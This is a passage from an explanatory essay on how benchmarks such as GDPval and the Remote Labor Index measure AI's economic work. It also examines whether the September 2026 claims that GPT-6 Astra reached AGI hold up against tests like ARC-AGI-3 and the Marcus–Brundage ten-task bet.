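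A team might do better still. If five generalists each had an independent 36% chance of being right, at least one would have the correct diagnosis in 89% of cases, compared with the AI's 83%. But doctors' errors are not independent, because a case that misleads one is likely to mislead others, and the team would still have to recognise which member was right. Its actual score could be well below 89%, and only a trial would show whether it beat the AI.

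The most useful comparison depends on where the system will be used. The conditions in Microsoft's study resemble those of a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialists nearby, but a large hospital would learn more from a comparison with its own teams. GDPval likewise compares the AI's work with that of one professional, although in many offices a supervisor would review the professional's work before it went out.

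### What an average over occupations hides

Patwardhan and colleagues found that all the models did badly in some occupations, while several came close to matching the professionals in others. Agents' Last Exam shows a similar spread. With partial credit, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 25% in education. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether AI could do a teacher's work.

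The overall score also depends on how much each occupation counts. GDPval used wages to choose its occupations but then gave each the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers. Here is an invented example with three occupations:

| Occupation | AI's win-or-tie rate | Workers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 80% | 2 million | $120,000 |
| Nurses | 40% | 3 million | $80,000 |
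| Concierges | 90% | 100,000 | $40,000 |

If the occupations count equally, the average is 70%. Weighting them by the number of workers gives 57%, because nurses are the largest group, and weighting them by total wages gives 60%. The real results of the Remote Labor Index also change when projects are weighted by price. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by price. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same automation rate, 2.1%, but the projects Grok completed were worth $858 and those Claude completed were worth $1,280.

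All three benchmarks leave out physical work. Under GDPval's 60% rule, an occupation can qualify even if a large part of it is physical, but the benchmark tests only the rest. For example, it may test whether a model can write a good care plan for a patient, but not whether it can change a dressing. GDPval also excludes tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and work with clients, such as tutoring.

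Even the digital part of a job is more than a list of tasks. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval would start after that decision, with clear instructions to write the brief, and end with the first draft, so it would not test whether the model could revise the brief after the client objected.

### Can such tests show that AI does "most" valuable work?

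GDPval provides direct evidence about one requirement in OpenAI's charter, that an AGI outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. Even with ties not counted as wins, GPT-5.2 Pro beat experienced professionals in 60% of comparisons. That result supports a claim about well-specified digital tasks in 44 occupations. Extending it to "most" work would require including the other occupations and deciding how much each counts. These would include physical work such as plumbing and surgery, which the charter does not exclude.

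The Remote Labor Index is better evidence about the charter's other requirement, a high degree of autonomy, because the AI has to take a whole project from the brief to work a client would accept. Claude Fable 5 failed to do so in 84% of projects, which makes it hard to claim that it could replace freelancers in general. But the benchmark is weighted towards visual work, so the model could still be highly autonomous in accounting or law, and newer models may do better.

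Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI systems achieved near-perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, jobs would change more than disappear. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. An AI could then outperform people at most of the tasks in valuable work while people still held most of the jobs. The charter's definition does not specify whether "work" means the tasks or the jobs, and benchmark scores cannot resolve that ambiguity.

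## Did the measures agree when AGI was claimed in September 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, OpenAI's president had said he thought AGI had arrived, and the head of the company that makes OpenAI's chips had announced it as fact. ARC Prize declined to call the model an AGI, despite its near-perfect score on ARC Prize's own benchmark.

### What Brockman and Huang said

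Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented his view as a personal one. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to StudioMeyer, when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it "a much more gray, fuzzy thing", then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was less definite about which model would qualify. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold. OpenAI listed benchmark results in its launch post but did not claim AGI there.

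Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made the claim without qualification, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, as Fortune (2026) reports. An incentive would not make the claim false, but Huang offered no test that others could use to check it. He had also declared AGI in March, when he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

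Neither man named a definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out a few days later. The Next Web says Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert, notes in Information Age that this phrase does not specify which humans or which tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting it was "sort of" here.

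### Was Astra even a large advance?

Astra's improvement over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by benchmark. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score comes from ARC Prize, and the other figures here come from OpenAI's launch post.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | – |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks on a computer) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
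| AutomationBench (office routines) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Astra looks like a new kind of model in the first three rows, but on the Intelligence Index it barely improved on Sol and trailed a rival. TNW reports that Astra made up far fewer answers than Sol on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test and did better on long projects, but worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

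*Fortune* also compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five figures had changed after the launch, according to TNW. Astra's rate of made-up answers on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise. That much noise is too small to explain Astra's gain on AutomationBench, but it could easily reverse the order of two models on DeepSWE.

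### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Astra had its own results on some of them, such as ARC-AGI-3, but the evidence for others came from earlier GPT models. The society also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

The imitation game falls into the second group, since GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had passed versions of it. The Lovelace Test also belongs there. To pass it, a machine must produce something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. This test suits hand-written programs better than language models, because engineers can rarely trace how a large neural network arrived at a particular sentence. An ordinary reply might therefore pass if the judges applied the rule literally.

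Results from an earlier model are reasonable evidence about its successor, but they cannot replace testing it, because Astra did worse than Sol on some tasks.

Physical tests are a larger gap. Nobody appears to have sent a robot controlled by Astra into a stranger's kitchen to make coffee, or enrolled one at a university. Reaction speed is a basic difficulty for language models in such tests. When Anthropic let models control simulated robots directly, many would have failed by reacting too slowly, so it paused the simulation while they worked out each move, which would not be possible in a real kitchen.

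The society also warned against crediting one system with the feats of several. Otherwise, a chess program, a translation program and a calculator could count as one fairly general system, although none can use the others' knowledge. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof. Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check, and verified it. The discovery shows what OpenAI's systems can do, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

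The same rule applies to failures. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop, fell behind on the rent, granted leave too freely and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The article appeared a week after Astra's release, so other models must have made most of those decisions.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus replied to Huang with a standard he had agreed on in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The two listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do at least eight by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

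Under their rules, ten completely separate systems would not count, but engineers may adapt a system to each task within reasonable limits, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide.

| Task | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | No known test to this standard |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | No known test to this standard |
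| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without made-up facts | Doubtful. Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, though a writer could look facts up |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong for the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, which do not require quick reactions |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Praise from a legal software company in OpenAI's launch post, but no test of this task |
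| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Weak. Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, a test of software changes |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | No known success |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | No known success |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help | Strong in mathematics, but the Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model |
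| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Strong. Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof, though the agreed test is 20 papers out of 20 |

On this evidence, Astra has a good case for two tasks, and AI systems in general for three. Marcus counted one or two for Astra, according to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. But most of the remaining tasks have not been tested. The bet is about technical feasibility, and under its terms, the judges should not reject a task merely because no system has attempted it. The final count could therefore be much higher without any further progress in AI.

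The standard is also stricter than human level. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as ones that ordinary adults could be expected to do, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. Someone who could do all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need two from the last group to pass, such as writing a great screenplay and making a great scientific discovery, and hardly anyone alive could do that. A machine that fails the test may therefore still have as much breadth as a typical person.

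In another respect it is lenient, because a system may fail any two tasks and so could pass without being able to follow a film or a novel. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks.

### The case that AGI had already arrived

Seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability, using people as the guide to how much is enough. They point to models that had passed the Turing test, achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped mathematicians prove theorems. They argue that nobody would hesitate to call a person who did all this intelligent.

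Chen and colleagues then reject requirements for general intelligence that no human would meet. They argue that it does not require perfection, because a physicist can be generally intelligent without having Einstein's insight, or universality, because no individual can do every mental task and some animals have abilities that humans lack.

This is a good argument against requiring a machine to do everything, and so against reading ARC Prize's "any skill" too strictly or treating 100% as the only score that matters in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is a weaker argument against the more modest requirement that a system should not fail at things nearly everyone can do. Few people can do physics as well as Einstein, but nearly all remember the next day whom they met. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat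 if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If he is right, Astra has failures that the argument about perfection does not excuse.

Chen and colleagues could answer that a person with severe amnesia is still generally intelligent, so a single gap need not disqualify a system. That seems right about the meaning of "intelligent", but it helps less in judging whether a system could take over a person's work, because someone with severe amnesia would struggle in most jobs.

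Another objection concerns how the abilities were acquired. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn and reason better. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. Chen and colleagues instead judge a system by the range of things it can now do.

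Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued with Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI was already here, gives a reason to expect that range to be wide. He suggests to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. For example, predicting the next word of a text on chemistry or law requires knowing something about the subject. Human abilities are less tied to language, since some patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess.

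The philosopher Edward Feser replied to a group of academics, apparently Chen and colleagues, that their definition of intelligence is too loose. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* endorses his reply. His objection has some merit, because "enough" breadth and depth does not specify a score. But a stricter definition would need its own defence, and the argument from people's limitations would still apply to it.

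### When the definition was worth money

For several years, declaring AGI would have had legal consequences. OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights only to technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had been reached. The vagueness of the term favoured OpenAI, since its board could in principle have ended Microsoft's access to new models with a declaration that no test could have disproved.

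The reported threshold of $100 billion in profit would have made such a judgement much harder to use, because OpenAI was losing money at the time. The threshold also meant that a very capable system might not count as AGI if competition kept its price low.

In October 2025 the two companies announced a different arrangement, in which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, and the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft, depended on the panel's decision. The companies did not say in the announcement which test the experts would use, so the experts would have had to choose a definition themselves.

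That trigger was gone by the time Astra appeared. Huxiu reports that a fixed term had replaced it, so the relevant rights now depend on dates rather than on what AI can do. Brockman told journalists at the launch briefing that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration could have cost Microsoft money and would have sent the question to the panel, but in September 2026 he could say "we're there" without either consequence.

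The term AGI still has commercial value. Walsh argues in Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Better evidence would settle some of the disputes over Astra. Anyone with access to the model could test Walsh's prediction by giving the same tasks to it and to some eight-year-olds. Evidence could also settle Marcus's main doubt, which is about how robust the model's ability is. In a first reaction quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he calls the ARC-AGI result impressive but says robustness is the key question, and he expects many problems in open-ended, real-world tasks. Huxiu gives one sign that he may be right. The length of task the model can handle alone drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

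Evidence on OpenAI's own definition was also missing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the company had left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do. Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about whether learning from enormous amounts of text disqualifies language models. Huang and ARC Prize drew opposite conclusions from the same benchmark result. The consultancy Forrester sided with Huang, but set a much lower bar. In its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the first stage of AGI is a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system would not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy.

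Johnson fits neither group. She does not think the public evidence shows that Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. More test results would not change her mind unless researchers first agreed on what they were testing.

Huxiu argues that if a model had really crossed the AGI threshold, people would have stopped arguing about it. That would follow only if everyone used the same threshold. Language models reached AGI years ago by Agüera y Arcas's definition, and the argument has continued.
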